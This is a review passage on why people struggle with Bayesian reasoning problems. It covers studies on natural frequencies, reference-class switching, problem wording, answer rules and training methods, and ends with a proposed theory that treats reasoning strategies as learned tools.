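Some people never use the counts. Weber, Binder and Krauss (2018), in *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies*, gave two problems to 180 students at the University of Regensburg, most of whom were training to teach mathematics. Each student got one problem in probabilities and the other in natural frequencies, and had to write down all calculations.

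One problem was about heroin addiction. Of 100,000 people, 10 are addicted. All 10 have fresh needle marks, and so do 190 of the other 99,990. What proportion of the people with needle marks are addicted? The answer is 10 out of 200, or 5%. The researchers asked for a proportion because students can express it either way. The results for both problems together were:

| Format of the text | Format of the student's calculation | Share of students who did this | Share of them who succeeded |
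|---|---|---|---|
| Natural frequencies | Natural frequencies | 51% | 61% |
| Natural frequencies | Probabilities | 49% | 9% |
| Probabilities | Natural frequencies | 18% | 53% |
| Probabilities | Probabilities | 82% | 13% |

Almost half of the students who received counts turned them into percentages. In the heroin problem, the 10 addicts become 0.01% and the 190 others with needle marks become 0.19%. The student then has to multiply the base rate back in. Based on the figures in the table, students who converted made up about 70% of those who failed with natural frequencies.

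Weber and colleagues attribute this to *Einstellung*, the tendency to stick with a familiar method when an easier one is available. In the classic 1942 experiment, people learned a complicated way to measure out water with three jars, and most kept using it on later problems that had a much simpler solution. German pupils practise calculating with probabilities for years and seldom see natural frequencies. Weber and colleagues also suspect that some students think counts are not proper mathematics.

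The students who kept the counts do not seem to have been better at mathematics. The 42 students training for the most academic type of school solved 50% of their problems, and the others solved 21%. But the two groups calculated with counts about equally often, in 32% and 35% of their solutions.

The gap between 61% and 9% probably overstates the effect of keeping the counts. When a student mixed the two formats, the researchers classified the solution by its crucial step, so a student who added 10 and 190 counted as using frequencies. That student had already found the reference class, which is most of the solution. Every student had to draw a tree diagram or look at one, and German pupils know these diagrams from school with probabilities on the branches, which may have encouraged some to convert the counts to probabilities. Even among these mathematically trained students, 39% of those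 who kept the counts failed.

### The number of steps

People may also fail because the problem takes more than one step. Ayal and Beyth-Marom tested this with 234 Israeli students and a mammography problem in natural frequencies. In every version, 8 of 10 women with cancer and 92 of 990 women without it tested positive, so 8 of the 100 women who tested positive had cancer. The versions gave different parts of this information, so they required different numbers of steps. When the question asked for a number of women, 55% of students succeeded with one step, 21% with two, 23% with three and 10% with four.

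Most of the drop comes between one step and two, and the extra addition is unlikely to explain it. The one-step text gave students the reference class by stating that 100 women had tested positive and that 92 of them did not have cancer. The two-step text was an ordinary natural-frequency problem, in which students had to work out the group of women with positive tests themselves. Its 21% success rate is close to the average of 24% in the meta-analysis. The question mentioned a new sample of 100 women with positive tests, so students only had to write down the 8 given in the text, but four out of five did not realise that this was the number they needed. Since each group had only about 30 students, the smaller differences between two, three and four steps may be due to chance.

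Ayal and Beyth-Marom also found that people do better when the question is in the same format as the data. In another experiment, 166 students judged a device that classifies insurance claims as honest or dishonest. Every version of the problem could be solved in one step, and the answer was 50 out of 200, or 25%.

| | Question in frequencies | Question in probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Data in frequencies | 37% | 20% |
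| Data in probabilities | 10% | 33% |

Students whose data and question were in the same format succeeded more often (35% against 15%) and answered faster (71 seconds on average against 95). They did about as well when both were in probabilities as when both were in frequencies, which suggests that frequencies have little advantage when the number of steps is the same. But the one-step probability version stated that 75% of the claimants classified as dishonest had filed valid claims, so students only had to subtract 75% from 100% and did not have to make a Bayesian inference.

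McDowell and Jacobs's meta-analysis does not fit well with the finding on matching formats. It found that natural frequencies had a smaller advantage when the answer was also in frequencies, whereas Ayal and Beyth-Marom's theory implies a larger one. The meta-analysis compares experiments that differ in many other ways, so the experiment on matching is better evidence about its effect. Still, a mismatch between text and question can't be the main reason for failure, because most people also fail when the two match.

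### Having to switch the reference class

The sharp drop after one step fits an explanation that Johnson and Tubau tested directly in *Structural mapping in statistical word problems*. They told students in Barcelona about 100 people, 20 of whom had a virus. Sixteen of these 20 reacted to a test, and so did 24 of the 80 uninfected people. Some students had to say how many of all the people reacted (40 out of 100). Others got the Bayesian question of how many of those who reacted were infected (16 out of 40). Both questions require adding 16 and 24.

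Almost everyone answered the easier question correctly. On the Bayesian question, 61% succeeded when it was about the people in the text, and 36% when it was about a new group of similar people. Many experimenters use the second wording.

Johnson and Tubau attribute the difficulty to a change in the role of the people who react. In the text, these people are always part of a larger group: 16 of the 20 infected people and 24 of the 80 uninfected ones. The easier question also treats them as a part, this time of all 100 people. In the Bayesian question, they become the whole, and the solver has to say what part of them is infected. The most common error in the version about the people in the text was to give the hit rate, 16 out of 20, which keeps the roles unchanged.

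In a second study, 123 students answered both questions in turn, starting with the easy one. Nearly all worked out that 40 people had reacted, which is the denominator for the Bayesian question. Yet only 80% answered that question correctly when it was about the same people, and 59% when it was about a new group. Johnson and Tubau accept the nested-sets account in general but think it leaves out this difficulty. Even when a text makes every group clear, the reader may still have to regroup the people.

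Unlike a sentence, a picture doesn't fix these roles. In *From reading numbers to seeing ratios*, Tubau, Rodríguez-Ferreiro and colleagues used this difference to test the explanation against its rivals. In their second experiment, 116 students got information about mammograms and high blood pressure either as icon arrays or as natural frequencies in words. They estimated two probabilities for each topic. For mammograms, these were the probability that a woman tests positive, which keeps the roles from the text, and the probability that a woman who tests positive has cancer, which changes them.

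| Estimate | Icon array | Natural frequencies in words |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a positive test (same roles) | 72% | 69% |
| Probability of the disease, given a positive test (changed roles) | 68% | 22% |

Icons helped only when the roles changed. If they helped because they show individuals, or because they make the sets clearer, they should have helped with both estimates. The students with icons also seemed to understand the ratio better. In the first experiment, among their correct answers that did not use 10 or 100 as the total, a third were simplified, such as "1 of 3" for "12 of 36". Only one student with natural frequencies simplified an answer this way.

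The same experiment shows how much the benefit of natural frequencies depends on the question. When students had to give the probability for one person, 11% succeeded with natural frequencies and 5% with percentages, a difference that was not reliable. With icons, 77% succeeded. Natural frequencies in words evidently help little when the question asks for the probability of a single event instead of asking about the groups in the text.

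### Wording and reading

The other experiments by Sirota and colleagues suggest that many people have trouble even earlier, when they read the problem. The researchers reworded medical screening problems from previous studies without changing the numbers. The original prenatal problem said that a woman whose child has Down's syndrome will not necessarily test positive, then that "12 of every 15 such women" will. The new version stated directly that 12 of the 15 women whose child has Down's syndrome will test positive. Its sentence about false alarms began "In addition to those 12 women", and its question named the two groups in the order people had to fill them in.

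Across the seven experiments, with 4,909 adults, 1% to 4% solved the problems with the original wording and 10% to 28% with the new wording, an average gain of 14.6 percentage points. With the original wording, natural frequencies were not reliably better than probabilities in any of the three experiments that compared them.

But clear wording was not enough without counts. In the sixth experiment, 23% of people given the new wording succeeded with natural frequencies, but only 4% did with percentages. The percentages were easy to work with, such as 80% of 10%. This goes against the idea that any clear description of the groups works as well as counts, although people given percentages still had more calculations to choose and carry out.

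In the fifth experiment, the researchers tested the parts of the new wording separately. A better question alone raised success from 2% to 6%, not a reliable gain, and a better description of the numbers alone raised it to 11%. Both together raised it to 21%. The phrase "in addition to" in the new wording nearly gives the method away, because it suggests that the reader should add.

Two other changes had little effect in Sirota's second experiment, where 1.9% of people succeeded with the original wording. Asking about the people in the text instead of a new sample, which had raised success among Johnson and Tubau's students by 25 points, brought success to 3.1%. Explaining why healthy people test positive brought it to 3.5%, although in 2007 Krynski and Tenenbaum had raised success on the mammography problem from 16% to 42% by mentioning that a harmless cyst can cause a positive result. Perhaps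 these changes help only people who already understand most of the text.

The low scores partly reflect who took part and the type of problem they were given. The participants were members of the public, who earned about 30 pence for a three-minute task in most of the experiments, and most people find medical problems harder than others. Many participants did not neglect the base rate. In the first experiment, 70 of the 198 people who saw the original wording gave the base rate as their answer, usually as 100 out of 10,000.

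Sirota and colleagues conclude that people have to be good readers to solve these problems, but they did not measure reading skill. They infer this from the effect of the wording and from research showing that reading comprehension predicts success on other mathematical word problems. But a simpler text also leaves more working memory free, so it could help good readers too. To test the role of reading skill, researchers would have to check whether the new wording helps weak readers more than strong ones.

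### Six rules for answering

People who don't find the right calculation still give an answer. In 2023 Woike, Hertwig and Gigerenzer tried to explain more than 10,000 answers to probability problems by six rules, as Fenwick and colleagues describe. One is Bayes' theorem, and the other five use only one or two of the three numbers. For the mammography problem, with its base rate of 1%, hit rate of 80% and false-alarm rate of 9.6%, the rules give these answers:

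| Rule | Calculation | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Representativeness | hit rate | 80% |
| Base rate only | base rate | 1% |
| False-alarm complement | 100% − 9.6% | 90.4% |
| Likelihood subtraction | 80% − 9.6% | 70.4% |
| Joint occurrence | 1% × 80% | 0.8% |
| Bayes' theorem | 0.8% / (0.8% + 9.5%) | 7.8% |

An answer counted as matching a rule only if it was within 0.1 percentage points of the rule's result. The six rules together accounted for about 64% of the answers, more than any theory that assumes everyone reasons the same way. In three further experiments, people whose answers matched Bayes' theorem took longer, and nearly all of them reported using all three numbers. People whose answers matched another rule reported using fewer.

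These results strengthen the doubts about the term "base-rate neglect". Three of the five wrong rules leave out the base rate, one uses only the base rate, and one combines it with the hit rate but omits the false alarms. Any single explanation for why people fail with percentages, including the mismatch between percentages and an adapted mind, would have to account for these different errors.

With this method, rounding can make it hard to tell which rule a person used. In the mammography problem, a person who works out 0.8% and rounds it to 1% would seem to have used only the base rate. On a strict reading of the 0.1-point limit, someone who rounds 7.8% to 8% would not count as Bayesian.

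A deeper objection, from Fenwick and colleagues, is that a right answer doesn't show how the person got it. A child who can't multiply may still solve 3 × 5 by adding 5 + 5 + 5. Similarly, a person who uses all three numbers in the mammography problem may have imagined 1,000 women and counted. Weber's students who turned percentages into counts did something like this, and Woike's method would have classified their correct answers as uses of Bayes' theorem.

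### What people learn from training

If people answer with whatever rule they have, teaching them a better one should help. Fenwick and colleagues review experiments that did this. In 2001 Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer taught some people to insert the numbers into Bayes' theorem and others to turn the percentages into natural frequencies with a grid or a tree. Hardly anyone could solve the problems beforehand. Immediately afterwards, about 60% succeeded with the formula and between 75% and 90% with natural frequencies, including on problems they had not seen before.

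Five weeks later, the people who had learned natural frequencies still did well, but success with the formula had fallen to about 20%. Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer took this as support for the ecological account, which holds that natural frequencies suit the mind. A simpler explanation is that people can rebuild the tree if they remember only to start with 1,000 women, but have no way to work out where the false-alarm rate belongs in the formula once they forget.

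People did not always forget the formula, however. When Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer promised a reward for good performance, those who had learned it kept a success rate of about 70%. Some said in interviews that they had practised to earn the bonus. Natural frequencies may therefore be easier to remember without practice, but people can also learn to use probabilities and keep using them.

Kurzenhäuser and Hoffrage found a similar difference after a one-hour class for medical students. Two months later, 47% of the students taught frequency trees solved a problem, compared with 16% of those taught the formula. But a frequency tree shows both counts and nested groups, so we can't tell from either experiment whether people learned to use the counts or the nesting.

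The 2015 training study by Sirota, Kostovičová and Vallée-Tourangeau tested whether people learn to convert information into natural frequencies or to see how the groups fit together. If they learn to convert, examples in frequencies should teach them more, but if they learn to see how the groups fit together, examples about one person's chances should work equally well. Some students trained with frequency examples and others with examples about one person's chances, all with pictures. Success rose to between 64% and 74% and was still about 55% after a week. The Bayes factor for no difference between the two kinds of training was 5, which is moderate evidence that both work equally well.

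The researchers concluded that people learn a set structure. This is plausible, but if chances are natural frequencies under another name, as Gigerenzer and his colleagues argue, the two groups got nearly the same training. Both groups also had pictures, which may have produced most of the improvement. A stronger test would compare natural frequencies with partitive percentages, which are clearly not counts.

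The best method also depends on what a person already knows. In 2024 Kim and colleagues taught South Korean medical students either to draw a natural-frequency tree or to use the formula. About 86% succeeded after either kind of training. Students who had never studied such problems gained more from the tree, while those who already knew the formula often did as well or better with formula training. This resembles the Regensburg result, where students went back to the probabilities they knew from school, but in Korea the familiar method worked, probably because the students had just practised it.

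The table compares the results. A dash means that Fenwick and colleagues' review gives no figure.

| Study and method | Right after training | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer, formula | about 60% | about 20% after five weeks, or 70% with a reward |
| Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer, natural frequencies | 75–90% | still high after five weeks |
| Kurzenhäuser and Hoffrage, formula | – | 16% after two months |
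| Kurzenhäuser and Hoffrage, frequency trees | – | 47% after two months |
| Sirota and colleagues, chances or frequencies with pictures | 64–74% | about 55% after one week |
| Kim and colleagues, formula or frequency tree | about 86% | – |

In 2025 Steib and colleagues compared four computer courses with a control group among 515 students of law and medicine. All four courses helped, but students with better marks in mathematics gained more, which the researchers call a Matthew effect. A course that used double trees helped students of all abilities. A double tree divides the same people first by disease and then by test result, and also in the reverse order. It shows both groupings that Johnson and Tubau's students had to switch between.

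In an experiment by Kunzelmann and colleagues, advanced medical students looked for the answer in a double tree that already contained it. They succeeded in 73% of cases with probabilities and 80% with natural frequencies. The format matters much less when the regrouping is already done for the reader.

### Are both accounts about tools that people learn?

These results led Fenwick, Campitelli and Thompson to propose in August 2026 that researchers stop treating the two accounts as rivals. They start from Gigerenzer's adaptive toolbox of simple rules. Fenwick and colleagues add that people acquire many of these tools by learning, as chess players and radiologists do. They suggest five families of tools for Bayesian problems:

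- formal tools, such as Bayes' theorem
- representations, such as frequency trees and icon arrays, which a practised person can also picture without paper
- structural tools, such as dividing people into subsets or switching to a new reference class
- causal tools, such as thinking about what else could produce a positive test
- reading tools, such as breaking up a long sentence to see which group it refers to

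On this view, the ecological account explains why beginners find one tool, the natural-frequency tree, easy to use, and the nested-sets account describes another tool. No tool is best for every purpose. A frequency tree for one test has four counts in its bottom row, and each further test doubles that number, so a tree for ten tests has 2,048. A doctor who has to combine many findings therefore needs another method.

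Research on expertise may show how such tools develop. In one experiment that Fenwick and colleagues discuss, students learned to recall more than 80 digits, compared with the usual seven or so, by grouping them as running times. They used what they knew about running to store the digits, though their memory capacity had not grown. Similarly, a trained statistician might see at once that a problem calls for a new reference class, while a beginner has to search for the right one and keep all the groups in mind.

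This implies that tests of general ability, such as cognitive reflection, should predict people's success less well as they gain expertise, because practised steps demand less attention. Neither of the older accounts makes this prediction. Fenwick and colleagues also expect experts to do well with percentages, and cite their own unpublished experiments in which mathematically trained people did. Both older accounts allow for this, but neither explains how people learn to do it.

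The prediction about ability will be hard to test, because success rates near 100% cause the same trouble as rates near zero. If higher ability always multiplied the odds of success by 4, it would raise a success rate of 33% to 67%, but an expert's rate of 90% only to 97%. A fair study needs problems that experts often get wrong, perhaps ones that involve several tests instead of one.

The evidence on the prediction is mixed. In Steib's experiment, students who were already good at mathematics gained more from a course, so a short course can make prior knowledge matter more. Fenwick and colleagues could reply that mathematical knowledge is a form of expertise and that a few hours of training are too short to make anyone an expert. But if the gap between stronger and weaker students kept growing over years of practice, that would count against them.

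A bigger problem is that the theory doesn't yet explain how people choose a tool. Fenwick and colleagues admit that nobody has specified or tested this, and they describe their proposal as a research programme. With five families of tools, a supporter can attribute any success to a tool the person had and any failure to one the person lacked or didn't choose. To make the theory testable, Fenwick and colleagues would have to predict from a person's training which method that person will use on a given problem. Kim's results suggest one such prediction, that people who learned the formula first will do at least as well with percentages as with counts.

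The comparison of experts and beginners that they recommend could also show whether natural frequencies keep a special advantage. If statisticians who work with probabilities every day still found problems easier in counts when both formats required the same number of steps, it would be hard to attribute this to the tools they had learned, and the ecological account would explain it better.
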